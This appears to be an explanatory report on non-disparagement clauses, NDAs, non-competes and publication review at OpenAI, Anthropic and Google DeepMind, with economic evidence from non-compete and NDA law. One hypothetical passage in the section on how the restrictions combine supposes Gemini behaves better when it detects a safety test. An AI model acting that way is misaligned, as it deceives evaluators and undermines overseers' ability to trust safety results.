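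More than 500 people may have signed, and AIWI counts only five who have publicly said that OpenAI released them. That is weak evidence that the others are still bound, because most former employees probably saw no reason to announce their release. After the release, about half a dozen people Piper had interviewed earlier told her that they had been freed, as did many others, and nobody told her that OpenAI had left them out.

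The message did not promise critics equal access to tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That statement does not address whether criticizing OpenAI could affect their ability to sell.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024 a critic said that Anthropic, too, had asked some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July, acknowledging that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, which give departing employees extra pay, and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

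McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. The company had started removing them on 1 June and would not enforce those already signed. Anyone who had signed them could now say so, even if they had promised to keep them secret. Like OpenAI, Anthropic made an exception for mutual agreements.

One startup founder defended Anthropic by pointing out that such clauses are common. An investor and a law firm had each given him a severance template for his own company, both with non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. An employer may be unable to answer a dismissed employee's criticism without revealing private information about other staff, so it offers money to avoid the argument. Secrecy also stops other employees from demanding the same payment. Someone who would rather speak freely can turn the offer down and lose a few weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned.

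That explanation of how the clauses got into Anthropic's paperwork is fair, but it does not excuse OpenAI's threat to take back earned equity. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual". Even a corporate lawyer who thought most of OpenAI's terms were normal objected to the seven-day deadline and said 21 days was more typical.

A ban on criticism can do harm at a frontier lab even though such clauses are common. Few people have seen from the inside how these labs handle dangerous models, and without them governments have few ways to learn whether a lab's public account is true.

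Anthropic's published policy on whistleblowing has since gone further than its competitors' policies. AIWI reports that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's January 2026 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that neither NDAs nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored 0. The scores reflect what the companies have published, so they do not show how a company would treat a whistleblower.

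### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Five former OpenAI employees signed by name: Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six from OpenAI signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. The signatories from Google DeepMind were Ramana Kumar, who had left, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

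The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than they disclose. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements allow them to raise concerns only with the companies. Whistleblower laws gave them little help because those laws focus on illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

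They made four requests:

| Request to AI companies | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Do not ban criticism about risks, or punish it through vested equity | OpenAI and Anthropic dropped non-disparagement from their standard exit terms |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI has an internal hotline for anonymous reports |
| Let staff raise concerns with these bodies and the public, while protecting trade secrets | OpenAI's published policy recognises a right to report to government agencies |
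| Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No frontier lab is known to have agreed |

The letter did little to bring about the first two changes, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun to remove the clauses before it appeared, and OpenAI's hotline dated from April. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which it said had long been in place. AIWI warns that the policy's protection against retaliation may not be legally binding and that the process is not clearly independent of OpenAI's executives and lawyers.

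The fourth request would have done the most for safety research, since it would have let an employee publish an alarming test result if the company had no adequate way to deal with it. It is also the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would have to judge whether the other processes had failed, and the published material might include trade secrets.

OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its hotline. Google did not respond to journalists. The letter had more influence on lawmakers. California's 2025 AI safety law protects some whistleblowers, and the expert report behind it cited the letter's proposals.

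### The complaint to the securities regulator

One or more OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, that OpenAI's agreements broke an SEC rule. The rule forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible violations of securities law, including through confidentiality agreements. The complaint became public in July 2024.

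In a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July, whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate OpenAI's old agreements and review the company's efforts to fix them (Shah, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*). They also asked it to enforce its rules "swiftly and aggressively" (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). The SEC had already set a precedent by penalising the engineering company KBR over the wording of an NDA.

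Five senators wrote to Altman that month to ask whether OpenAI had removed any terms it could use to punish employees for raising concerns. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked about possible SEC investigations and how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities.

The SEC has not announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint, AIWI reports. It often keeps investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the agreements and decided not to act. No regulator has publicly ruled on whether the agreements were lawful. OpenAI changed its terms under pressure from journalists and its own staff, and another company could still try similar terms.

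### How much criticism the agreements prevented

The best evidence comes from former employees who answered a public call in 2024 to say whether their exit agreements still bound them. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed one when she left OpenAI. She wrote that, as far as she could recall, fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. It had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity, and she had assumed that the ban on criticism did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

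Barnes thought that signing had probably also influenced her because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. She said that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to criticise labs honestly outside a small circle of trusted people. She attributed this mainly to confidentiality agreements, a wish to be seen as neutral experts, and the labs' informal power. For example, a lab can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

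Her account suggests that deleting the clause would remove only a small part of the pressure to keep quiet. But she was recalling her motives, and few people find it easy to admit that money kept them silent. The people most worried about OpenAI's reaction were also the least likely to reply.

Hilton doubted that the agreements had much effect on people who went on to work in AI policy or safety testing, because they already avoid attacking individual companies. Others replied that a hidden agreement matters more when a normally neutral official needs to criticise a lab. Outsiders who tried to work out who was bound made mistakes, and at least three of the people they listed said they had never signed.

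It is unclear from the timing of public criticism whether the agreements had kept former employees quiet. Five former employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name twelve days after OpenAI's message releasing people from the ban. But Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of a safety team, had written before the release that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Piper's reporting had also given critics an audience and a subject, so more of them might have spoken even if OpenAI had released nobody.

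A more recent resignation suggests that former staff can now speak more freely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before it would have vested. He lost it because he left early, not because he criticised the company. He still owned equity in OpenAI when he criticised it. He may have trusted OpenAI's 2024 promise, or he may have been willing to risk losing that equity.

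### Lost criticism and lost research results

A non-disparagement agreement adds little to an NDA's restrictions on sharing research results. As Barnes pointed out, an employee's NDA already forbids criticism based on what they saw inside the company. The non-disparagement agreement additionally restricts only criticism based on public information. When OpenAI released its former staff from these agreements, they could call the company reckless, but their NDAs still barred them from publishing the experiments that had led them to think so.

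Public criticism from insiders therefore tends to be general. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo's charge that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI. The "Right to Warn" letter describes no specific incident or test result. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what competitive pressure might lead to.

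Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, writes in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that he focused on emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them did not violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He freely criticises the company's choice of products and its approach to alignment. He also describes how he lost faith in the work, but gives no data that readers could use to judge whether he was right.

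OpenAI's release of its former staff from the ban on criticism did not free them to disclose facts about its safety tests. Such facts can be more useful than an insider's opinion. For example, Grassley's letter cites a newspaper report that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. A customer or regulator who knew that could ask for the tests to be repeated.

The ban on criticism could affect even research that people did after leaving OpenAI. Suppose a former employee joins an AI safety startup and finds, using only the public version of an OpenAI model, that it helps users make weapons. No NDA covers this new result, but publishing it could harm OpenAI's reputation. Under the old agreement, the researcher might have softened the conclusion or left the work to a colleague. No one has publicly identified a safety finding that the agreement suppressed in this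 way, but while it was in force, anyone who explained their silence would have broken it.

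## Google DeepMind's non-competes, lifetime criticism ban and publication review

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, in 2023. Many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, where employers have more power over departing staff than in California. Since 2025, journalists have reported that the lab makes some staff wait before they join a competitor, that some London contracts ban criticism of Google for life, and that the lab delays or blocks some research papers. Most of the details come from anonymous current and former employees.

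### Up to a year away from rival labs

Business Insider reported the terms of DeepMind's non-competes in April 2025. Former employees said the length depended on seniority and role, according to TechSpot. Researchers and engineers on important projects such as Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, often had six-month non-competes, and senior researchers could have year-long ones. Some employees spent that time on garden leave with full pay.

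Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who was by then a vice president at Microsoft, had already complained on X on 26 March. He wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He called the contracts an "abuse of power" and urged people not to sign them. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) also quotes his view that no American corporation should have so much power, "especially in Europe".

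Microsoft competes with DeepMind for researchers, so de Freitas had a commercial reason to object. He also said that people were asking him for jobs because their managers had told them this was the way to get promoted, so some of them may have wanted an outside offer more than they wanted to leave.

Google replied that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used non-competes "selectively" because of the sensitive nature of its work. Six months is about typical for a British non-compete, according to UK government figures, but AI changes faster than the fields most British employers work in. One former DeepMind employee said a year is "forever in AI" and asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?"

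As a hypothetical example, suppose half of what a researcher knows about a lab's unpublished work goes out of date every six months. If the researcher joins a rival after a six-month non-compete, half of that knowledge is still current. After a year, a quarter is. The second six months therefore give Google half as much extra protection as the first, though the researcher has to wait just as long.

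A non-compete also holds back safety knowledge that Google has little commercial reason to protect. Someone who knows how to make Gemini more capable may also know which safety tests give misleading results. An NDA could restrict the first kind of knowledge and exempt the second, but a ban on working for a rival delays both from reaching that rival.

Non-competes may hurt AI safety startups more than large labs. TechSpot reports that some DeepMind employees missed opportunities at startups that would not wait months for them, while others considered moving to California, where courts do not enforce non-competes. A startup with enough money for 18 months can't hold a job open for a year as easily as Meta can, so DeepMind's non-competes might push researchers towards its biggest competitors. It is not publicly known whether DeepMind would count a safety startup as a rival, but someone on garden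 leave cannot work for one in any case.

### Whether the non-competes kept people

Many DeepMind researchers have left for rivals anyway. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks about 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, at least 60% joined a direct competitor, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

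DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Slower hiring alone could explain this fall. A lab that went from 120 hires and 10 departures to 20 hires and 10 departures would show the same change. The 2025 ratios were 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic, but OpenAI and Anthropic were also growing much faster than DeepMind.

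These figures can't show how many people would have left without the non-competes. They cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, including those in California. Zeki relies on public information, which may not show when someone on garden leave stopped working. A better test would compare departures from DeepMind's London and California offices, but Nolan does not give separate figures.

The non-competes probably did little to deter the most sought-after researchers from leaving. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Waiting six months on full pay is a minor drawback when the new offer is worth several times one's salary. The non-competes may still have achieved what Google wanted if the researchers' knowledge was out of date by the time they started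 work elsewhere.

### A lifetime ban on criticism

On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some London staff had contracts barring them from criticising Google even after they left. The newspaper had read one contract and interviewed two unnamed current employees who feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google has not disclosed how many people the ban covers.

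Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many employees had accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job. OpenAI, by contrast, had presented its ban to departing staff and threatened to take back equity they had already earned. Google is not reported to have made such a threat. But new recruits can hardly know what they will want to criticise years later. They also get a job in return for signing, so they could not easily argue in court, as OpenAI's former staff could have, that the company gave them nothing for their promise.

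The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She resigned on 20 October over Google's military work, including its cloud computing contract with Israel and a classified agreement with the Pentagon. She then criticised Google to the BBC and other media, knowing that her contract forbade it. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Breese (2026) reports that Liguori had always been prepared to lose her job but thought that "being sued by Google is different".

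Other British employees then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some compared the ban to George Orwell's *1984*.

Liguori's complaints were about military contracts, but some of her supporters say the ban also discourages warnings about AI safety. Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (2026) reproduces an October post by Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, who wrote that staff were scared to speak out about both subjects. One employee told the Washington Post that insiders speaking up is often the only way the public learns about harms from AI. As with OpenAI's agreements, no one has publicly identified a specific safety finding that the clause suppressed.

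Google said it does not enforce the ban against former employees. It also removed the ban on criticism after employment from new hires' contracts, though these apparently still forbid public criticism during employment. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and the company says staff can raise concerns through internal channels.

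Liguori's experience suggests that employees cannot always raise concerns internally. She told Breese that a senior manager refused to let her raise the Israeli contract at a team meeting, and that someone deleted news articles she had shared if they contained the word "genocide". Google might treat a worrying test result differently from a political dispute, but an employee who has tried the internal channels without success may have no other way to raise a concern.

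Staff want Google to delete the lifetime ban from existing contracts too. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes one as saying, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." An executive's assurance protects staff less than a change to the contract would, because if Google's managers changed their minds, a former employee might have to prove in court that the company had promised not to sue. Google may have started with new contracts because they were easier to change, but few employees would refuse an amendment that gave them more freedom.

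Google may still make that change. Steinhorn (2026) reported on 1 December, in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that the company was looking to amend the old contracts. She also writes that Liguori had found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. That claim fits with OpenAI and Anthropic dropping non-disparagement from their standard exit terms in 2024, but it is hard to check because labs' employment contracts are mostly private.

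Some people have criticised Google openly after leaving. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the safety researcher Alex Turner says he sent chief executive Demis Hassabis a proposal to limit military use of Google's AI, and that senior policy staff neglected it until Google signed a deal without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It is unclear whether his contract contained the ban. His essay and Liguori's interviews show that determined critics will speak, but there is no such record of the people the clause deters.

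### The union vote

A union might give DeepMind's staff another way to change their contracts. In May 2026 two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of its London staff. Union members at DeepMind had backed the idea by 98%, but employees in general had not voted, Fortune (2026) reported. The unions wanted Google to end military uses of its AI, restore a pledge not to build weapons, and set up an independent ethics body, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*.

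Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November, after those talks, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, for a ballot. On 1 December, Steinhorn said the vote had yet to take place and would cover 1,200 staff.

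Winning the vote might not give staff a say over what they may publish or criticise. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind says a union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, while the organisers also want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds.

Even a union with narrow bargaining rights could speak for employees who are afraid to speak for themselves. John Chadfield, a CWU official, told WIRED that DeepMind's managers had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google disputes this. Chadfield never signed a DeepMind employment contract, so its ban on criticism does not bind him, but employees could not give him confidential test results to publish.

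### Papers that DeepMind delays or blocks

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. Authors had to convince several people that a paper was worth publishing, according to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, but the reports do not identify who makes the final decision.

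ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that DeepMind blocked papers with sensitive information about Gemini or unflattering comparisons with competing models. It sometimes also blocked papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that the researchers had found weaknesses in models including OpenAI's.

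| Subject of the paper | What staff reported | Possible loss to safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic generative AI methods | Delays of up to six months | Small, unless the method also makes models safer |
| Sensitive details of Gemini | Blocked | Outsiders cannot check how Google built or tested it |
| Gemini doing worse than a rival | Blocked | Users may overestimate how well it works |
| Weaknesses in other companies' models | Sometimes blocked | Users may not learn about the risk |

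DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing, still published hundreds of papers a year, and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. It also argued that the new rules saved effort because researchers learned early what they could publish.

The number of papers does not show whether the review hides bad news. Suppose DeepMind's researchers run ten comparisons between Gemini and a rival model, and Gemini wins five. If the company publishes only those five, readers will be misled even if each paper is accurate, because they will see Gemini win every time.

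Google has a good commercial reason to be careful. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to build its GPT models. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," one researcher told the Financial Times, as quoted by Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. This reason applies much less to a paper showing that Gemini fails a safety test.

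It is unclear whether DeepMind exempts safety papers from the stricter rules. The company has reportedly blocked papers on vulnerabilities, which suggests that a safety-related subject does not guarantee publication. Security researchers often delay publishing such papers so that the developer can fix the flaw before criminals learn about it. That would justify waiting for a fix, but not blocking a paper because a competitor might take offence. Papers on general safety methods that reveal nothing about Gemini may be approved more easily.

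Safety information can also be late for reasons unrelated to the review of papers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had not appeared a week later, according to Fortune (2025). Meanwhile, people were using the model without being able to see Google's test results. No source connects the delay to the new publication rules.

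Restrictions at DeepMind matter to the whole field because many researchers build on its work. In 2022 it produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers, according to an analysis quoted by Sifted.

The stricter review may also have led some researchers to leave Google. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people left because of the restrictions. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring and retention had worsened as it tightened its publication rules. Rivals were also raising their pay offers at the time, so this is weak evidence that the rules caused the decline. But Apple had similar trouble recruiting researchers before it let them publish.

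Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, left DeepMind for Anthropic a month before the Financial Times report. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he recalls that Google Brain was by far the best place to do research "in an open environment" when he joined in 2018, but he writes that much had changed since then, most importantly the merger with DeepMind. He planned to stay at Anthropic for a year, the length of the longest reported DeepMind non-competes.

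### How the restrictions combine

Each restriction makes it harder to get around the others. A scientist whose employer blocks a paper could normally take a similar idea to another lab, or at least complain in public. The number of DeepMind employees who face all the restrictions at once is unknown, but senior London researchers who work on Gemini are the most likely to.

Suppose such a researcher discovers in January that Gemini behaves better when it detects a safety test. If DeepMind imposes a six-month embargo, the paper comes out in July. If DeepMind blocks the paper instead, the researcher might resign immediately to join a rival, but a year-long non-compete would delay the new job until the following January. The researcher cannot take the results along but can look for the same behaviour in the new employer's model. If that takes three months, the new paper comes out 15 months after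 the original discovery, whereas it could have come out after three months without the non-compete.

The second paper would be about a different company's model. Confidentiality would stop the researcher from revealing that Gemini had behaved in the same way, and the lifetime clause would forbid even a general complaint that Google blocks safety research. Google says it would not enforce that clause, but the researcher would still be bound by confidentiality. Gemini's users might read the paper without realising that its findings also applied to Gemini.

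## What changes in non-compete and NDA law did to movement, invention and speech

Changes in American state law have created natural experiments, which give clearer evidence than DeepMind's staff figures on whether non-competes keep people from leaving. Most of the workers studied were inventors in older industries, so the results apply to AI researchers only by analogy.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

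A 1905 law made non-competes void in Michigan. In March 1985 the state legislature repealed it as part of a wider antitrust reform, apparently without realising that the law contained this ban. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no mention of non-competes in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis. A local lawyer told them, "We backed our way into it." In 1987 the legislature required non-competes to be reasonable but did not bring back the ban.

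The case is useful because the repeal was accidental. If employers had lobbied for it because they were losing staff, whatever was causing people to leave could also have affected how often they changed jobs afterwards.

The study followed nearly 100,000 inventors who had patented before the repeal, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that continued not to enforce non-competes. The researchers counted a job move when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies, then compared the change in Michigan with that in the other states. Michigan's inventors moved more often after the repeal than before, but their moves increased more slowly than those of inventors in the other states.

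*Non-compete Agreements*, a later review by Marx and Fleming, puts the drop in inventors' mobility in Michigan at 8.1%. The 2008 draft of *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) had put it at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The published version reports a sharper drop among inventors who worked in narrow technical fields or whose skills were specific to their employer.

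Patent records don't show what happens to people who stop patenting, including those who leave their field, so Marx interviewed 52 randomly chosen patent holders in speech recognition. Of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs, a quarter had left the industry. One, who had a PhD and 20 years' experience, ended up doing data entry. She estimated that the employer whose non-compete kept her out of the field had added perhaps 2% to what she knew.

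None of those who left the field had been sued, but they left because they thought they might be. Others stayed in speech recognition and hid where they worked. At one company, new hires kept their names out of the telephone directory so their former employer wouldn't find them, and avoided telling old colleagues about their new jobs. A non-compete can therefore cut off informal exchanges between researchers even when it doesn't stop them from changing jobs.

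*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found a similar pattern across Michigan. After the repeal, technical professionals became more likely to switch industries than similar workers in other states, and those who switched earned less. Marx also found that Michigan inventors who changed jobs after 1985 were considerably more likely to join larger firms, which can better afford a lawsuit. That supports the suspicion that DeepMind's non-competes push researchers towards its biggest rivals and away from startups.

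### New companies and patents

A new company has to hire people who already know the field, and most of them work for someone else. In *Noncompete Covenants*, Samila and Sorenson (2011) tested whether non-competes make this hiring harder, using data on American metropolitan areas from 1993 to 2002. An increase in local venture capital increased patents, new firms and jobs more in states that restricted non-competes than in states that enforced them.

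Investors put money where they expect growth, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. Samila and Sorenson therefore looked at increases in venture capital that came from good returns on university endowments. Endowments invest partly through venture funds, so a good year for them brings more money to some regions for reasons that have little to do with local ideas. The result also held when they left out California.

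The evidence on new firms is mixed. In Michigan, the repeal does not seem to have reduced the rate at which startups appeared. Marx and Fleming also cite a survey in which 90% of venture capital contracts required the startup to use non-competes. Investors want their own startups to keep their engineers, even though startups in general may do better where engineers can leave.

*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) is the broadest study of how non-compete law affects invention. It scores how enforceable non-competes were in every state each year from 1991 to 2014 and finds 73 changes, nearly all of them from court rulings. In Virginia, for example, a judge held in 2002 that an employer had to offer more than continued employment in return for a non-compete signed after someone had started work. The main estimate compares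 15 states before and after their first change with 11 states whose law stayed the same.

| Outcome | Effect of an average-sized increase in enforceability |
|---|---|
| Patents in the state, weighted by later citations | 16–18% lower |
| Inventors' moves between employers | 3.5% lower |
| New business sites in innovative industries | 3.1% lower |
| Jobs created at those sites | 7.0% lower |
| R&D spending at listed companies, relative to assets | 10.4% higher |
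| Number of patents at listed companies | 26.8% lower |

Johnson and colleagues found little sign that companies that could stop their staff from leaving were keeping more inventions secret, which could have explained the fall in patents without a fall in invention. Listed companies were hardly any more likely to report having valuable trade secrets. Patents also seemed to fall for drugs and medical devices, where companies patent almost everything because rivals can easily copy the product, though that estimate is less certain.

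Patenting fell nationwide in technologies concentrated in states that tightened their rules, so inventors taking their ideas to other states doesn't fully explain the decline. *Innovation through Labor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2024) used a different record of law changes and found a 13% fall in patenting.

These effects are still surprisingly large, given that the average change in the law was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 3.5% fall in inventors' moves also seems too small to cause a 16% fall in patents by itself. Patents did not fall in five of the 15 states. The main estimate leaves out California and Washington, whose industries are most like today's AI industry, because patenting had not grown comparably in any other state. Including them increased the estimated loss.

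### Why companies spent more and invented less

The rise in R&D spending supports the usual argument for non-competes, that a company will spend more on research if its staff cannot take the results straight to a rival. The same argument applies to training. Marx and Fleming describe a study of senior executives by Garmaise, who found that where courts enforced non-competes, companies invested more in their managers' skills but managers invested less in their own.

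Garmaise also found that R&D spending was lower in those places, the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues found. The two studies used different companies and law changes. Even if Johnson and colleagues are right, their figures of 10.4% more R&D spending and 26.8% fewer patents suggest about a third fewer patents per dollar (0.732 ÷ 1.104 ≈ 0.66), assuming a company's assets stayed the same.

A likely reason is that researchers depend on ideas from outside their own company, and new colleagues bring many of them. Johnson and colleagues found that the number of patents citing another American company's work fell more than the number that did not, although the difference over the full ten years could be due to chance. Patenting also fell most in the technologies where inventors' job moves fell most. Non-competes seem to give each company more reason to do research but make everyone's research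 less productive.

Arrow expected protection to encourage research while limiting its use. Non-competes seem to reduce invention itself, at least as patents measure it.

### Clauses that work without a court

A ban on enforcing non-competes does not stop employers from putting them in contracts. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) found, in a survey of 11,500 American workers, that people with a non-compete changed jobs less often, and that those who did leave were more likely to go to a company that did not compete with their employer. This was true whether or not their state enforced non-competes.

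The survey does not prove that the clauses caused the difference, since employers may ask for them most often in jobs that people rarely leave anyway. But *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable non-competes bind them, and that this belief probably leads them to pass up better jobs. In states that do not enforce the clauses, about 70% of employees thought that courts would enforce them, according to the legal review site Jotwell.

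An experiment gives stronger evidence that non-competes themselves reduce movement between firms. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with two competing finance firms that made about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters. The researchers randomly chose which offers contained a non-compete. Removing the clause raised movement between the two firms by 36 to 52% and the workers' total earnings from them by 12 to 17%.

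Many recruiters did not seem to know about the non-compete clause until a firm reminded them of it after the job ended. *A Primer on the Economics of Non-Competes* (Starr, 2023) presents early results in which 76% of workers given an ordinary non-compete spent ten seconds or less reading it. Much of the clause's effect may therefore come from the letter an employer sends after a worker leaves.

Every contract in the experiment also included an NDA, and Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that removing the non-compete led to leaks. This suggests that an NDA can protect a company's information while leaving its staff free to move. But freelance recruiters know far fewer valuable secrets than researchers at a frontier lab do, so a lab could reasonably doubt that the result applies to its own staff.

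### What workers said after states narrowed NDAs

Beginning in 2019, three states barred employers from using NDAs to stop workers from talking about unlawful conduct, and strengthened protection against retaliation. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, compared employer reviews on Glassdoor before and after the change. Average ratings fell by about 5%, which would take a company from 3.6 stars out of 5 to about 3.4.

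Workers wrote more negative comments, were less likely to hide details about themselves when they did, and made more work-related complaints to federal agencies. These changes fit with people saying what they had previously been afraid to say, and workplaces had probably not become worse.

The seemingly small fall in ratings is an average over all employers, including many with nothing to hide. In the version published in 2026, Sockin and colleagues argue that NDAs also hurt good employers, because job seekers cannot tell them apart from bad ones whose staff have to keep quiet. An AI lab that tests its models thoroughly has the same problem if former employees of a careless lab cannot describe what they saw there.

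Workers speaking more freely may also have changed how companies behave. *Building Human Capital* cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that limits on NDAs led to many more workplace safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that workplace safety then improved and employers filled vacancies faster.

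Like the whistleblower laws that the "Right to Warn" signatories found inadequate, these laws deal with illegal conduct, so they would rarely let a researcher reveal a bad result from a safety test. Extending the idea to AI would be easier if lawmakers first required companies to run particular tests and report the results honestly.

### Non-compete law in December 2026

California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century. Under its code, a contract that stops anyone from working in a lawful profession is "to that extent void". Since 2024 the state has applied this rule regardless of where the employee signed the contract, though a British court would not have to follow it. The main exception covers people who sell a business. A frontier lab that buys an AI safety startup in San Francisco can therefore bar the founders who sold their shares from starting another one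 there.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, announced a national ban on non-competes in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The FTC appealed but dropped the appeal in September 2025. The ban was still unenforceable in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026).

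Starr explains in a research brief that most other states have traditionally decided case by case whether a clause is reasonable. Recent reforms have concentrated on health workers. Mathewes (2026), in *Why physician noncompetes are under fire*, reports that 14 states have limited restrictive clauses in health workers' contracts since 2024. Florida, by contrast, changed its law in 2025 to let employers bind some well-paid staff for up to four years.

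Two bills in Congress would restrict non-competes nationally. One, by Ro Khanna and Anna Paulina Luna, would ban them for people earning less than $100,000 a year (McGreevy, 2026, *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul*). Most researchers at frontier labs earn more than that, so the other bill, the Workforce Mobility Act, could help them more. It would limit non-competes for employees in general, with some exceptions (Congressman Scott Peters, 2026, *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity*).

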